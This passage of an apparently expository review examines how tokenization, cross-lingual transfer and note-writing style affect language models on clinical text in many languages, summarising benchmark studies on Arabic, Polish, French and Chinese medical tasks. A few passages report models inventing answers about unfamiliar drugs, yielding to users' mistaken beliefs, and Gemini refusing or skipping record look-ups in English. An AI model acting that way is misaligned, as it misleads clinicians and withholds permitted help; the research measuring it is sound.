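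Tokenizers also split English medical words. A BERT tokenizer splits "dexamethasone" into dex, ame, tha, son and e, according to *Evaluation of a prototype machine learning tool to semi-automate data extraction*. None of these pieces relates to the drug's chemistry. Balde, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of LLMs in Medical Text Summarization*, found that Llama 3.1's tokenizer used 1.07 tokens per word on English news and 1.21 on PubMed abstracts. This difference is small compared with the differences between languages.

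### Token counts by language

Gubler (2026), in *Tokka-Bench*, ran seven tokenizers, released between 2019 and 2025, on two megabytes of web text in each of 100 languages. The tokenizer of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, used 1.3 tokens per word in English, 1.5 in French and 1.7 in German. For Czech and Polish, Gubler gives a range of 2.2 to 3.7 tokens per word but does not say which tokenizer produced either figure. The higher figure probably comes from GPT-2's tokenizer, the oldest of the seven, since it did badly on most languages other than English.

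Gubler warns against comparing these figures across languages, partly because languages differ in what they write as one word. Heart failure is a single word in German, "Herzinsuffizienz", so a German word can carry more meaning than an English one and reasonably take more tokens. Counting the tokens in translations of the same sentences avoids this problem.

Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, did that for 111 languages with the tokenizer of Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Odia, an Indian language with tens of millions of speakers, needed about ten times as many tokens as English, even though the sentences had similar numbers of characters. Hindi needed over four times as many as English. Script predicted the count better than the amount of text and other resources available for a language. Hindi, though well resourced, needed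 far more tokens than many poorly resourced languages that use the Latin alphabet. The toy example would lead one to expect this, since a language in Latin script can reuse fragments of English and Spanish words. Odia and Burmese, which Qwen3 officially supports, also broke up far more than Māori, which it does not.

The number of tokens depends as much on the tokenizer as on the language. On Hindi text, Gubler found that the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 3 averaged 9.3 bytes per token, about three letters, while GPT-2's averaged 1.7 bytes. At the same price per token, a hospital in Delhi could therefore pay several times more to process the same Hindi note with one model than with another. All of these counts come from web pages and general sentences, and a note full of abbreviations may split differently.

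### Windows, cost and labels

A 2,000-word note comes to 2,600 tokens at 1.3 tokens per word and 7,400 tokens at 3.7. Encoders such as ClinicalBERT take in at most 512 tokens at a time, so software has to split the note into windows. The note fills 6 windows of about 390 words each at the lower rate and 15 windows of about 140 words each at the higher rate.

The model processes each window separately. If "Cr 1.9" comes at the end of one window and "metformin held" at the start of the next, the model labels the drug without access to the kidney result that explains why the team stopped it. The first note has 5 cuts between windows and the second has 14. Overlapping the windows by 128 tokens helps, but the notes then need 7 and 19 windows instead of 6 and 15.

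Recent generative models accept far longer texts, so a single note is rarely too long, though a patient's whole record can be. A window of 128,000 tokens would hold 49 copies of the first note and 17 of the second. With Qwen3's tokenizer, an Odia translation of the first note would take roughly 26,000 tokens, so fewer than five copies would fit. Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token, so the bill rises proportionally. Answers also take longer, because the model writes them one token at a time.

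Splitting words also complicates extraction, because the B, I and O labels are assigned to tokens rather than words. In *Automatic extraction of 12 cardiovascular concepts from German discharge letters*, a 2021 study of real hospital letters, the tokenizer split "Angina Pectoris" into Ang, ina, Pe, ctor and is. A model that labels every token must get all five labels right for the phrase to count as correct under exact matching. If each label were right 98% of the time, independently of the others, all five would be right 90% of the time, compared with 96% for a phrase of two tokens. Developers can avoid much of this problem by using only the label on the first token of each word. Despite this splitting, the BERT models in the German study still outperformed the older methods.

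### Typos, abbreviations and unusual splits

A typo can change how an entire word is split. With the toy vocabulary above, "cancer" is one token, but "cacner" becomes five (c, a, c, n and er), none of which is the token the model learned to associate with the disease. The abbreviation "ca", which many doctors use for cancer, becomes c and a. With only two tokens, it would not stand out in a count of tokens per word, but the model has to infer its meaning from the surrounding text because it could also mean calcium. An abbreviation gets its own token only if it is common in the training text, so one used in a single hospital or country does not.

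Typos change both a word's letters and how it is split into tokens. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) isolated the effect of the split by keeping the letters the same. For example, a model can receive "time" as one token, as "ti" and "me", or as four single letters. For each prompt, they drew splits at random from all the valid ones. They tested three models in 27 languages on reading comprehension, school mathematics and general knowledge questions. None of the tests used clinical notes.

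Random splits lowered Llama 3.1 8B's scores by 23.7% on average compared with the usual split, Qwen3 8B's by 11.4% and Gemma 3 12B's by 9.9%. Splitting all text into single characters lowered Llama's scores by 41%, Gemma's by 21% and Qwen3's by 16%. English was among the most stable languages, while Llama's scores dropped substantially in German, French and Portuguese. Random splits usually produce more tokens, so Ghosh and Jyothi repeated one test with splits within 5% of the usual number. Most of the loss remained, so where the text is cut affects scores even when the number of tokens is similar.

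These results probably understate the problem for some languages. The main analysis left out nine languages, including Bengali, Tamil and Nepali, because Qwen3's ordinary tokenizer already splits them almost into single characters, leaving little to vary. The results may also overstate the problem in practice, because the splits were much stranger than those a few typos would produce and the three models are small by current standards. Qwen3's 14-billion-parameter version was affected somewhat less than the 8-billion one.

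Ghosh and Jyothi also tried a remedy, fine-tuning Qwen3 8B on English questions that each appeared many times with different splits. Average accuracy across languages on the same kind of question rose from 78.3% to 81.8% with the usual splits and from 71.8% to 74.8% with random ones. But the relative loss from random splits was 8.5% before fine-tuning and 8.6% after. Fine-tuning on the questions repeated thirty times with the usual split gave most of the same gain (81.2% and 73.7%). Ghosh and Jyothi call their remedy effective, but it mostly made the model better at the questions and did little to reduce its sensitivity to splits.

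### Arabic exam questions

The clearest medical evidence on whether fragmentation lowers accuracy comes from Abouzahir, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks*. They took 4,989 multiple-choice questions written in Arabic for medical exams, translated them into English with Google Translate, and tested six open models on both versions. The tokens-per-word figures are for each model's own tokenizer, where they measured it.

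| Model | Tokens per word, Arabic | Tokens per word, English | Accuracy, Arabic | Accuracy, English | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.39 | 1.52 | 62.4 | 62.9 | 0.5 |
| MedGemma 27B | | | 49.2 | 52.3 | 3.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 2.06 | 1.56 | 50.3 | 57.8 | 7.5 |
| Meditron 3 70B | 2.45 | 1.60 | 50.5 | 58.8 | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.42 | 1.60 | 42.1 | 57.6 | 15.5 |
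| Med42 70B | 2.42 | 1.60 | 33.6 | 53.2 | 19.6 |

(The paper prints Meditron's gap as 8.92, but its own accuracy figures give 8.29.)

Fragmentation alone does not explain the accuracy gap between the two languages, because models that split Arabic about equally finely have very different gaps. DeepSeek-V3.2 splits Arabic almost as finely as Llama 3.3 does, yet its accuracy is nearly the same in both languages. Llama, Meditron and Med42 have almost identical token counts, but their gaps range from 8 to 20 points. Mistral's tokenizer splits Arabic the least, but its gap is in the middle. The differences between these models' gaps must come mostly from their training, such as how much Arabic they learned from. Abouzahir and colleagues suggest something similar about DeepSeek, and they describe their study as diagnostic rather than causal.

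Some evidence suggests that longer token sequences reduce accuracy. Abouzahir and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the Arabic questions got longer but held fairly steady for the English ones. They checked this on only two models, DeepSeek and Med42, and longer questions may be harder in other ways. Token limits can also distort comparisons between languages. In one experiment, they capped explanations at 70 tokens in both languages, which with Llama's tokenizer allows about 44 English words but only 29 Arabic ones. A hospital that sets one token limit for all its summaries would cut the Arabic ones short in the same way.

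No one checked the machine translations, and any mistakes in them would have lowered the English scores, so the true gaps may be wider. The questions are also in formal Arabic, without the shorthand used in ward notes.

In the study, the tokenizer of CAMeLBERT, an encoder built for Arabic, used 1.76 tokens per word on the Arabic questions and 2.82 on the English ones. This shows that fragmentation depends on the tokenizer's training data and is not a property of Arabic.

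### Cause or companion

Languages that break into many tokens usually have little training text too, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. In *ALEE*, Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) tested models in more than 275 languages on deciding which of two nearly identical English sentences matched a sentence in another language. Scores tended to be lower for languages that break into more tokens, with correlations between −0.52 and −0.79 on three sets of sentences. They tended to be higher for languages with more training text, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.77 on the two sets where the researchers calculated them. Because the correlations are similar in size, they cannot establish which factor lowers scores.

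Training models that differ only in their tokenizers isolates the effect of how words are split. Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) did this with 54 tokenizers and 31 languages in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, keeping the training text and model design the same in the main comparison. They scored each model by how well it predicted unseen text. Prediction got worse for each of the 31 languages when that language was left out of the text used to build the tokenizer, so bad splits do cause some harm. Going from a tokenizer built on six languages to one built on all 31 improved prediction in 30 of them and made no measurable difference to English, which suggests that developers can include more languages with little loss in performance.

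Giving languages with little training text a larger share of the tokenizer's sample hurt them, although it should have helped. Tamil, one of the two languages with the least training text, received the largest share in one experiment and had the largest loss of any language. Meister and colleagues suspect that the model had too little Tamil text to learn what the new Tamil tokens meant. When they repeated the test with enough text that the model never saw a document twice, Tamil's loss was about half as large. This supports the view that a language needs both a good split and enough training text. The models were small, with 1.27 billion parameters, and were tested on predicting text, not on medical tasks.

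Token counts are also a poor guide to which model to choose. Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, compared 159 models in nine languages. In one family of 14 models that differed only in their tokenizers, average scores varied by 3 to 8 points within a language, so the choice of tokenizer mattered. Yet none of the 29 tokenizer measures they tried predicted scores reliably across tasks, languages and model families. Meister and colleagues ranked tokenizers with 89% accuracy using nine such measures, but they were predicting how well models predicted text, and those models shared the same training recipe. Hospitals choose between models that differ in many other ways besides their tokenizers.

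Splitting words into many tokens may matter most in languages with little training data. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how well models work out how events relate in time. In Hausa, models were less accurate when dates were split into more tokens (a correlation of −0.58), but this relationship was weak or absent in English, German and Chinese. Clinical notes are full of dates, so this is a plausible source of errors in notes written in languages with little training data, though the test did not use clinical notes.

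### Adding words to the vocabulary

Developers can fix a poor split without building a new model by adding tokens to the existing model's vocabulary, a method called vocabulary expansion. They often choose the new tokens by running more merges on text in the target language. They then give each new token a starting numerical representation, commonly the average of its old pieces' representations, and continue pretraining so that the model learns to use it. In the toy example, adding "kanker" would replace four tokens with one, and its representation would start as the average of those for k, an, k and er.

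Adding tokens to a model's vocabulary can reduce the number needed to represent a text. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) doubled the vocabulary of a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model from 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. Texts took fewer tokens, especially in non-Latin scripts, and translation scores rose from 17.8 to 22.5 out of English and from 35.9 to 38.7 into English. *Building Patient Journeys in Hebrew* (2025) found that a few thousand new tokens reduced the number needed to represent real medical records, and that 3,000 tokens chosen by a more careful method did better than 2,011 chosen by a simple one. An early Korean example, *A pre-trained BERT for Korean medical natural language processing*, added 10,562 medical terms to its vocabulary in 2022.

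Adding medical words to a model's vocabulary helps even in English. Balde and colleagues did this with four general models, and medical experts rated the resulting summaries as more relevant and more faithful to the source. The sources were journal abstracts, not health notes.

Changing the splits to reduce the token count can also reduce accuracy, because the model was pretrained only on the old splits. The new ones are unfamiliar, much like the random splits that Ghosh and Jyothi tested. When Mehta and colleagues chose new tokens by frequency and used a larger sample of text to expand Qwen3's vocabulary, performance in some languages dropped by more than 60%.

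They got better results by adding only pieces that the model could already put together internally. Their method checks each layer to see whether the model has combined a word's fragments into a representation of the whole word or a longer part of it. If so, that representation becomes the starting point for the new token. This kept most of the accuracy in Odia and Burmese while using many fewer tokens. It did worse in languages that Qwen3 does not support, such as Amharic and Scottish Gaelic, because the model had formed few such representations. This also helps explain how DeepSeek could do so well on badly fragmented Arabic, since a model with enough training in a language can reassemble its words.

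Most tokenizers first apply fixed rules that cut text at spaces, punctuation and certain characters, and merges cannot cross those cuts. *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* (2026) reports that for Nepali, these rules stall the usual way of adding tokens, so developers also have to repair the rules.

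## How far medical knowledge learned in English carries over

A model that can reassemble a Polish word from its fragments still needs medical knowledge. In the invented note, the team paused metformin because the drug can build up when the kidneys work badly. That fact appears much more often in English textbooks, articles and web pages than in Polish ones. Researchers call it cross-lingual transfer when a model learns such a fact mainly from English text and can still use it when a doctor asks in Polish. Models are trained on so little medical writing in non-dominant languages that most of their medical knowledge in those languages probably comes from this transfer.

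### How a model can share a fact between languages

*On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) describes the usual account of transfer. The model turns a Polish question into an internal representation close to the one it would form for the same question in English, finds the answer there, and expresses it in Polish. On this account, a fact learned once would be available in every language the model can process.

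Experiments that look inside models support this account for simple ideas. In 2025, Anthropic asked its model Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same features, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers can match to concepts, became active in all three languages. The features for smallness and oppositeness triggered one for largeness, which the model then put into the language of the question. Larger models shared more between languages than smaller ones. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained their own models on different mixtures of languages. They also found highly similar features across languages, with a separate process for turning them into each language's words.

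How much a particular model shares between languages is harder to determine. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) compared four published measures of sharing on 21 models and found that they disagreed. When the researchers controlled for model size, model family and task, only one measure still predicted how well abilities carried over between languages. Findings about "small", one of the most common words in any language, may also not apply to most drug names, which are less common.

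### Rare words, local drugs and local rules

A model can recall a fact correctly in one language and give a false answer in another. In a controlled experiment, *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) traces such failures to models storing the same fact separately for each language. This separation begins very early in training and depends on how easily the model can tell the languages apart. That helps explain why models tend to share less knowledge between English and languages that use a different script and have few words in common with it.

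Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, tested transfer by deleting facts from the second language's training text. They continued pretraining a small English model on about 60 billion tokens of Persian web text. In the strictest version, they first removed every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of their 500 test facts. For example, one fact was that Albert Einstein died in Princeton. If the model could still pick Princeton from five cities in a Persian sentence, either the fact had transferred from English or the model had guessed correctly.

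The test used wrong answers close to the right one to make guessing harder. For example, the options for an Iranian's birthplace were all large Iranian cities. Under these conditions, most of the facts the model had learned in English failed to carry over. The results looked much better with wrong answers drawn at random, because a Persian name alone suggests an Iranian city. Facts about people and things from the Persian-speaking world, which are far rarer in English text, transferred at close to chance level. Facts about the few whose names were common in English transferred moderately well.

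The model was tiny compared with current generative models, and the experiment did not test medical knowledge. Deleting every mention of a person also kept the model from learning that person's name in Persian, whereas any real model's training data mentions metformin in Polish many times. The experiment therefore probably exaggerates the problem for common drugs. It may be more accurate for rare diseases, or for drugs sold in only some countries.

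Metamizole is a common painkiller in much of Europe and Latin America, sold as Novalgin in Germany, Pyralgina in Poland and Nolotil in Spain. American regulators withdrew it in the 1970s because it can in rare cases destroy white blood cells, so American ward notes hardly mention it. A model would have to connect "Pyralgina" with metamizole to apply English warnings about the drug to a patient in Warsaw. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* reports a similar dependence on names for general facts in 17 languages. Models gave more consistent answers when their representations of a name lined up better across languages.

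Models sometimes answer a question in another language correctly, but in English. *PolyFact* (2026) describes this for languages with a Latin script, and reports that further training on facts made it worse for proper names. A doctor would understand an English drug name, but a program that searches the output for the local name might miss it.

A model may wrongly apply medical guidelines learned in English to countries that have different ones. For example, American guidelines count a blood pressure of 135/85 as hypertension, and European ones do not. A model that used the American threshold in every language would give consistent answers across languages, but they would be wrong under European guidelines. Few tests score knowledge of local rules separately from general medicine. *Performance of Large Language Models in the Non-English Context* (Yao, Duan and colleagues, 2025) does this.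 It tested seven models on the 600 questions of China's 2023 medical licensing exam. GPT-4o answered 86% of the 28 policy and ethics questions correctly, compared with 84% of the whole exam. Four of the five Chinese models did worse on policy and ethics than on the rest. These results give no sign that GPT-4o was applying American rules, though 28 questions is a very small sample.

### The same patient in two languages

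Two studies from 2026 gave models the same patient cases in two languages and asked for a diagnosis. At Nantes University Hospital, Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues (2026) prepared 180 short case descriptions in French, from 16 specialties, and translated them into English for *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models*. Two doctors scored every answer out of 18, with 3 points for the diagnosis and 15 for the reasoning.

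Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested six models on 30 cases based on real patients, in matched Polish and English versions. For each case, a model named three possible diagnoses, with the evidence for and against each and the tests that would confirm it. It then chose one diagnosis and decided whether the patient needed to be in hospital. Two doctors each scored all 360 answers out of 24.

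| Model | Compared with English | English lead in points | Lead as a share of full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | French | 0.08 of 18 | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | French | 0.37 of 18 | 2.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | French | 0.49 of 18 | 2.7% |
| BioMistral 7B | French | 0.78 of 18 | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | French | 0.91 of 18 | 5.1% |
| GPT-5 | Polish | −0.02 of 24 | −0.1% |
| Bielik 11B | Polish | 0.35 of 24 | 1.5% |
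| OpenBioLLM 70B | Polish | 2.78 of 24 | 11.6% |
| Meditron3 70B | Polish | 4.57 of 24 | 19.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Polish | 4.97 of 24 | 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Polish | 6.73 of 24 | 28.0% |

The differences for o3, GPT-5 and Bielik are small enough to be chance. The models that did worse in French did so by modest margins. Llama lost about one point out of 18, with only 0.11 of that from the diagnosis itself and the rest from the reasoning. It earned the mark for considering other possible diagnoses in 82% of ratings in English and 68% in French. Translation errors are unlikely to explain the English lead, because the cases were originally in French and errors would mostly have lowered the English scores.

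Bazoge and colleagues suggest that o3's similar scores in the two languages may be due to its better reasoning. I would be cautious about that, partly because its median score was 18 out of 18 in both languages, which left almost no room for a difference to show, as they acknowledge. The two doctors also hardly agreed on which of o3's answers were weaker, with an agreement score of about 0.2, where 1 is perfect.

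The Polish scoring sheet left more room for differences, and its two raters agreed almost perfectly (0.97). GPT-5 averaged about 19 points in both languages, with a margin of error of two points. On the final diagnosis alone, it was right in 97% of the English cases and 90% of the Polish ones. With 30 cases, that is a difference of two or three patients, and no model's difference was statistically reliable. But all six models were right more often in English, by 5 to 13 percentage points, which is harder to attribute to chance. However, they all worked from the same 30 cases, so a few unclear Polish versions could have lowered every model's Polish results.

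A small gap between a model's English and Polish scores is a poor reason to choose it. Bielik, which was built for Polish, scored about 11 points in both languages. Llama 3.3, which has about six times as many parameters, lost five points in Polish and still scored 12. A Polish hospital needs to know a model's Polish score and what kind of mistakes lie behind it. Qwen2.5, for example, made the right decision about hospital care for 28 of the 30 patients in English but only 23 in Polish.

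For similar models, the Polish gaps are several times larger than the French ones. Llama 3.1 405B lost 5% of the marks in French, while Llama 3.3 70B, released later the same year, lost 21% in Polish. French probably has more training text than Polish, and the Llama in the French study was nearly six times as large. The scoring may matter too. The Polish sheet gives separate marks for each diagnosis, argument and test, so a less detailed answer loses more marks.

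### Rare diseases in ten languages

A much larger study found that language made little difference. Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis*, tested GPT-4o and Meditron3 70B on 4,917 published cases of 360 genetic diseases in English and nine other languages, including Dutch and Japanese. GPT-4o listed the right disease first in 19.9% of cases in English and in 16.9% to 20.6% in the other languages. Meditron3 listed it among its first three guesses in 20.9% of cases in English and in 19.9% to 24.0% in the others.

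Meditron3 lost 19% of the marks in Polish, which was not among the ten languages. In Czech, a close relative of Polish that was included, its first guess was right only two percentage points less often than in English. The difference probably has more to do with the tests than with the model.

The rare-disease prompts contained no clinical prose. Curators had already read each patient's notes, decided which findings mattered and coded them with the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of about 19,000 terms for signs of disease. Experts had translated or checked the terms in each language, and a program then inserted them into fixed sentences. The patient in the invented note would be described roughly as a 68-year-old woman with breathlessness and pleural effusion and without chest pain.

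The models were also told to reply in English, because the scoring program needed English disease names. Chimirri and colleagues tried GPT-4o without this instruction on 100 cases in Italian, German and Spanish, and saw no consistent difference. Their study mainly tests whether models reach the same diseases from a standard medical term in Czech or Japanese as from the English term. They mostly do, which is good evidence that medical knowledge carries over, since most medical literature is in English.

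The percentages make performance look slightly more even across languages than it was, because they leave out cases without a usable diagnosis. GPT-4o had 247 of these in Japanese and one in English. It put the right disease first 978 times in English and 790 times in Japanese, about a fifth fewer. The cases came from published reports, and Chimirri and colleagues think the models had probably seen some of them in training. The models may therefore have recalled some diagnoses, in any language, without reasoning about the case.

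### Languages with less training text

Each of those ten languages accounts for at least 1% of web pages. *CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models in 15 languages, including Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali. GPT-4o wrote the questions, 1,920 per language, from matching pages on MedlinePlus, a US government website with health information for the public in many languages, and from some of the US regulator's drug documents. The questions test how trustworthy a model is, for example whether it makes things up, gives in to a user's mistaken belief or reveals private details.

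Ghosh and colleagues conclude that models do best in high-resource languages, which have plenty of text and other data, and worst in low-resource ones. This fits the results of their honesty test, which measures how often a model responds that it is unsure instead of giving a wrong answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91% in the middle group (Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali) and 84% in the low-resource group (Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali). Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, fell from 91% to about 25%.

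Other tasks fit this pattern less well. On prompts designed to elicit harmful advice, the very small Qwen2 1.5B refused 70% of the time in low-resource languages and 45% in high-resource ones. The higher refusal rate may not reflect caution, since a model that cannot follow a question in Hausa is unlikely to give a dangerous answer to it. On a task that measures how often a model fills a blank with a gender-neutral word such as "they", Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84% in the middle group and 57% in the high-resource one. But Bengali pronouns do not mark gender, so grammar may account for part of that difference.

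The most direct evidence on rare names comes from a test with drugs approved in 2025, after the models' training had ended. The correct response was to say that the drug was unfamiliar. The three commercial models did so about nine times in ten in every group of languages. The three medical models did so in only 29% to 39% of cases in high-resource languages and 48% to 68% in low-resource ones. Because the medical models gave unfounded answers most often in high-resource languages, a comparison between languages can miss this more serious fault.

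In *Multilingual Disparities in Large Language Model–Based Symptom Detection for Global Disease Surveillance* (October 2026), Jannah, Nishiyama and colleagues had GPT-5 label 640 invented social media posts in each of 12 languages for eight symptoms and illnesses. F1 was 0.81 in Japanese, 0.79 in English, 0.78 in Thai and 0.72 in Lao. GPT-5 found 77% of the true labels in Japanese and 66% in Lao, so a health agency using it to watch for outbreaks would miss more illness in Laos than in Japan.

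Scores for diarrhoea and headache were similar across languages, but those for hay fever split the languages into two groups, with average F1 scores of 0.87 and 0.61. All the languages in the lower group are Southeast Asian. Jannah and colleagues point out that researchers report hay fever less often in that region, so there may be little text about it in those languages. That fits the Persian experiment, in which rare subjects transferred worst. But only 46 of the 640 posts are labelled as hay fever, so a few mistakes change the score a lot.

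Some of the errors may come from the test itself. The posts were originally in Japanese, and the translations kept the original labels. *Sipon* in Filipino and *pilek* in Indonesian can mean either a cold or a runny nose. When a translator uses *sipon* for the Japanese word for a cold, GPT-5 is marked wrong for labelling it a runny nose, although a Filipino reader might do the same. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised F1 across all the languages from 0.76 to 0.81, while giving the instructions in the local language raised it only to 0.77.

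### Higher scores in Chinese

Du, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, found a gap in the opposite direction. Their benchmark, PhysAssistBench, has a model act as a doctor's assistant with access to a patient's electronic record. The benchmark contains 324 sessions of four requests each, built from real patient records at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The model has to decide when to look something up, when to question a simulated patient and what to enter in the record. It passes a session if it earns at least 60% of the marks on each request.

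| Model | Sessions passed in English | Sessions passed in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.1% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23.5% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.3% | 18.8% |
| GLM-5 (China) | 21.3% | 26.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (China) | 20.7% | 19.4% |

All four models made outside China passed more sessions in Chinese than in English, and Gemini had the largest gap, at 11.4 points. Medical knowledge is unlikely to be the reason, because the model can look up most of the facts it needs in the record. Du and colleagues examined the requests that Gemini passed in Chinese but failed in English. In 23% of them, it had skipped look-ups in English that it made in Chinese, and in another 3% it had refused to answer. They suggest that English training text contains many disclaimers that AI systems have no access to medical records, which makes the model less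 likely to look. That is plausible but speculative, and it would account for only about a quarter of these failures.

Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, marked the answers. Human annotators agreed with it on 95% of the items they checked, but they checked only GLM-5's answers, so it may have marked some models slightly more leniently in Chinese. In the Chinese sessions, requests were translated into Chinese but clinical notes were left in English. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026), accuracy mostly fell when documents were in a different language from the question. PhysAssistBench may have avoided this drop because many of its look-ups return laboratory values and prescriptions, which need little translation.

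Translation probably explains some of the other cases in which models did worse in English. GPT-4o scored 83.8% on the Chinese licensing exam in Chinese and 81.0% on an English translation, a gap that Yao and colleagues suspect came from translation errors. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) reports that almost all the models tested did better on Chinese and Korean questions in the original than in English, even Llama 3 models, which mostly answered in English anyway. GPT-5 scored best on the symptom posts in Japanese, their original language.

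Scores on the exam and the symptom posts were two to three points higher in the original language than in English translation. English leads Russian by about as much in BRIDGE's translated sentence pairs, where English is the original, so its lead may come as much from being the original as from its larger share of the training text. The French study, by contrast, may understate the advantage of English, which scored higher there despite being the translation.

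### What a translated case leaves out

Translation keeps the medical content the same, which makes the comparison between languages fair, but it also removes much of what is distinctive about French notes. A French doctor might begin the invented note with "ATCD : HTA, DT2", meaning a history of high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, whereas test cases usually spell such things out. The French cases also contained everything needed to reach the diagnosis, while a ward note may leave out the decisive finding because the writer's colleagues already know it. The Polish cases arranged the history, examination and laboratory results under standard headings. PhysAssistBench is the only one of these tests that uses real hospital records, and its notes are in English.

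A poor result on these tests is therefore better evidence of how a model will handle real notes than a good one. If Qwen2.5 reasons much worse about a tidy case in Polish than in English, it is unlikely to do better with an untidy Polish one. GPT-5's equal totals in Polish and English do not show that it can cope with Polish shorthand. The gap between languages may also differ in size on real notes, because hospitals often want a model to extract what a note contains, which takes less medical knowledge than a diagnosis. Of these tests, only PhysAssistBench includes models released in 2026, and newer models have already overtaken those.

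A more realistic test than translating notes would have bilingual doctors, in Montreal for example, write up the same patients in both languages, using their usual shorthand. The difference between a model's two scores would then include the effect of the abbreviations and writing habits that translation removes.

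## How writing style changes a model's output

The abbreviations and habits that translation strips out of a note also differ between doctors who share a language. On the second day, one doctor might write of the woman in the invented note, "Breathlessness improving on IV furosemide. Creatinine still raised, so metformin remains on hold." Another might write, "SOB better. Cr 1.8. Cont." The next doctor on the ward would understand either note, but a model reading the second has to infer that "Cont." means both continuing the furosemide and keeping metformin on hold.

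Six habits cause most of the trouble, shown here with invented examples:

| Habit | Example | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Abbreviations | "Hx MS" | MS can be multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve |
| Dropped verbs | "Plan: aspirin" | The model lists aspirin as a drug the patient already takes |
| Templates | "Chest clear", filled in automatically for a patient with fluid around the lungs | The model reports a normal examination |
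| Copied text | "Day 2 of antibiotics", still in the note on day 6 | The model gives the wrong length of treatment |
| Typos | "hypotension" for "hypertension" | The model records the opposite problem |
| Hedging | "?PE, unlikely" | The model records a clot in the lung as a diagnosis |

Notes also differ in how they record measurements. *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (2026) lists heart rate written as "HR" or "hr", oxygen saturation as "O2sat" or "SpO2", missing units, and commas or colons where a template has spaces. The "Cr 1.9" in the invented note has no unit, but it makes sense only in milligrams per decilitre, the usual American unit. A British laboratory would report the same result as about 168 micromoles per litre. If the woman moved between hospitals that use different units, a model that ignored units could mistake the change in the number for sudden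 kidney failure.

Shorthand can also make a model flag errors that are not there. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) tested models on finding and correcting mistakes in clinical text. When the prompt contained randomly chosen examples, phrases like "Pt c/o SOB" (patient complains of shortness of breath) often led models to misinterpret a sentence or change a correct one. Choosing examples that resembled the text and used similar abbreviations reduced both problems.

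Typing errors differ by writer and by language. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that produces artificial patient records and gives each imaginary staff member their own typo rate, so some write messier notes than others throughout a patient's stay. Japanese has a kind of typing error that English lacks. Writers type a word by its sound and choose from the characters the software offers, so a slip can produce a correctly written but different word. For example, *ijō* can be 異常 (abnormal) or 以上 (the above). *Performance Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Assisting Pathology Report Writing* (2026) included such conversion errors in a typo-correction test on 31 reports from a Japanese cancer hospital.

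Models often cope well with typos because the surrounding words make the meaning clear. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) cites an encoder, PhenoBCBERT, that still recognised signs of disease after researchers replaced random letters in the words. A misspelling that is also a real medical word, such as "hypotension" for "hypertension", is more dangerous because it doesn't look like an error.

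How confidently a statement is worded also affects a model's output. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) found that GPT-4o's accuracy on medical exam questions dropped when the prompt stated someone else's opinion as fact, and it advises users to phrase such opinions tentatively. Health notes often contain both firm and tentative statements. A referral letter may say "this is pneumonia" while the ward team, who know more about the patient, write "?pneumonia". A model that gave more weight to the firmer wording would follow the referral letter.

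### Ten physicians, the same ten cases

To separate a writer's style from the patient's illness, researchers need several doctors to write up the same patients. In *Toward Cross-Hospital Deployment of Natural Language Processing Systems*, Shimizu, Nishiyama and colleagues (2025) had ten physicians from different institutions do this in Japanese. Each physician rewrote the same ten board-exam-style cases, which included appendicitis, lung cancer and a heart attack, as progress notes in the style of their own practice. Two annotators then marked the disease names in the 100 notes.

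The team fine-tuned two models, a Japanese BERT and a version of Llama 3.1 8B with extra Japanese training, to find disease names. They fine-tuned each model once on 148 publicly available case reports and once on the physicians' notes, then tested both resulting versions on both kinds of text. They also gave GPT-4o, without fine-tuning it, the written annotation rules and either one labelled example or none. In the table, "reports → notes" means the training text or example came from the reports and the test text from the notes. Scores are F1 out of 100.

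| Model | Reports → reports | Reports → notes | Notes → notes | Notes → reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
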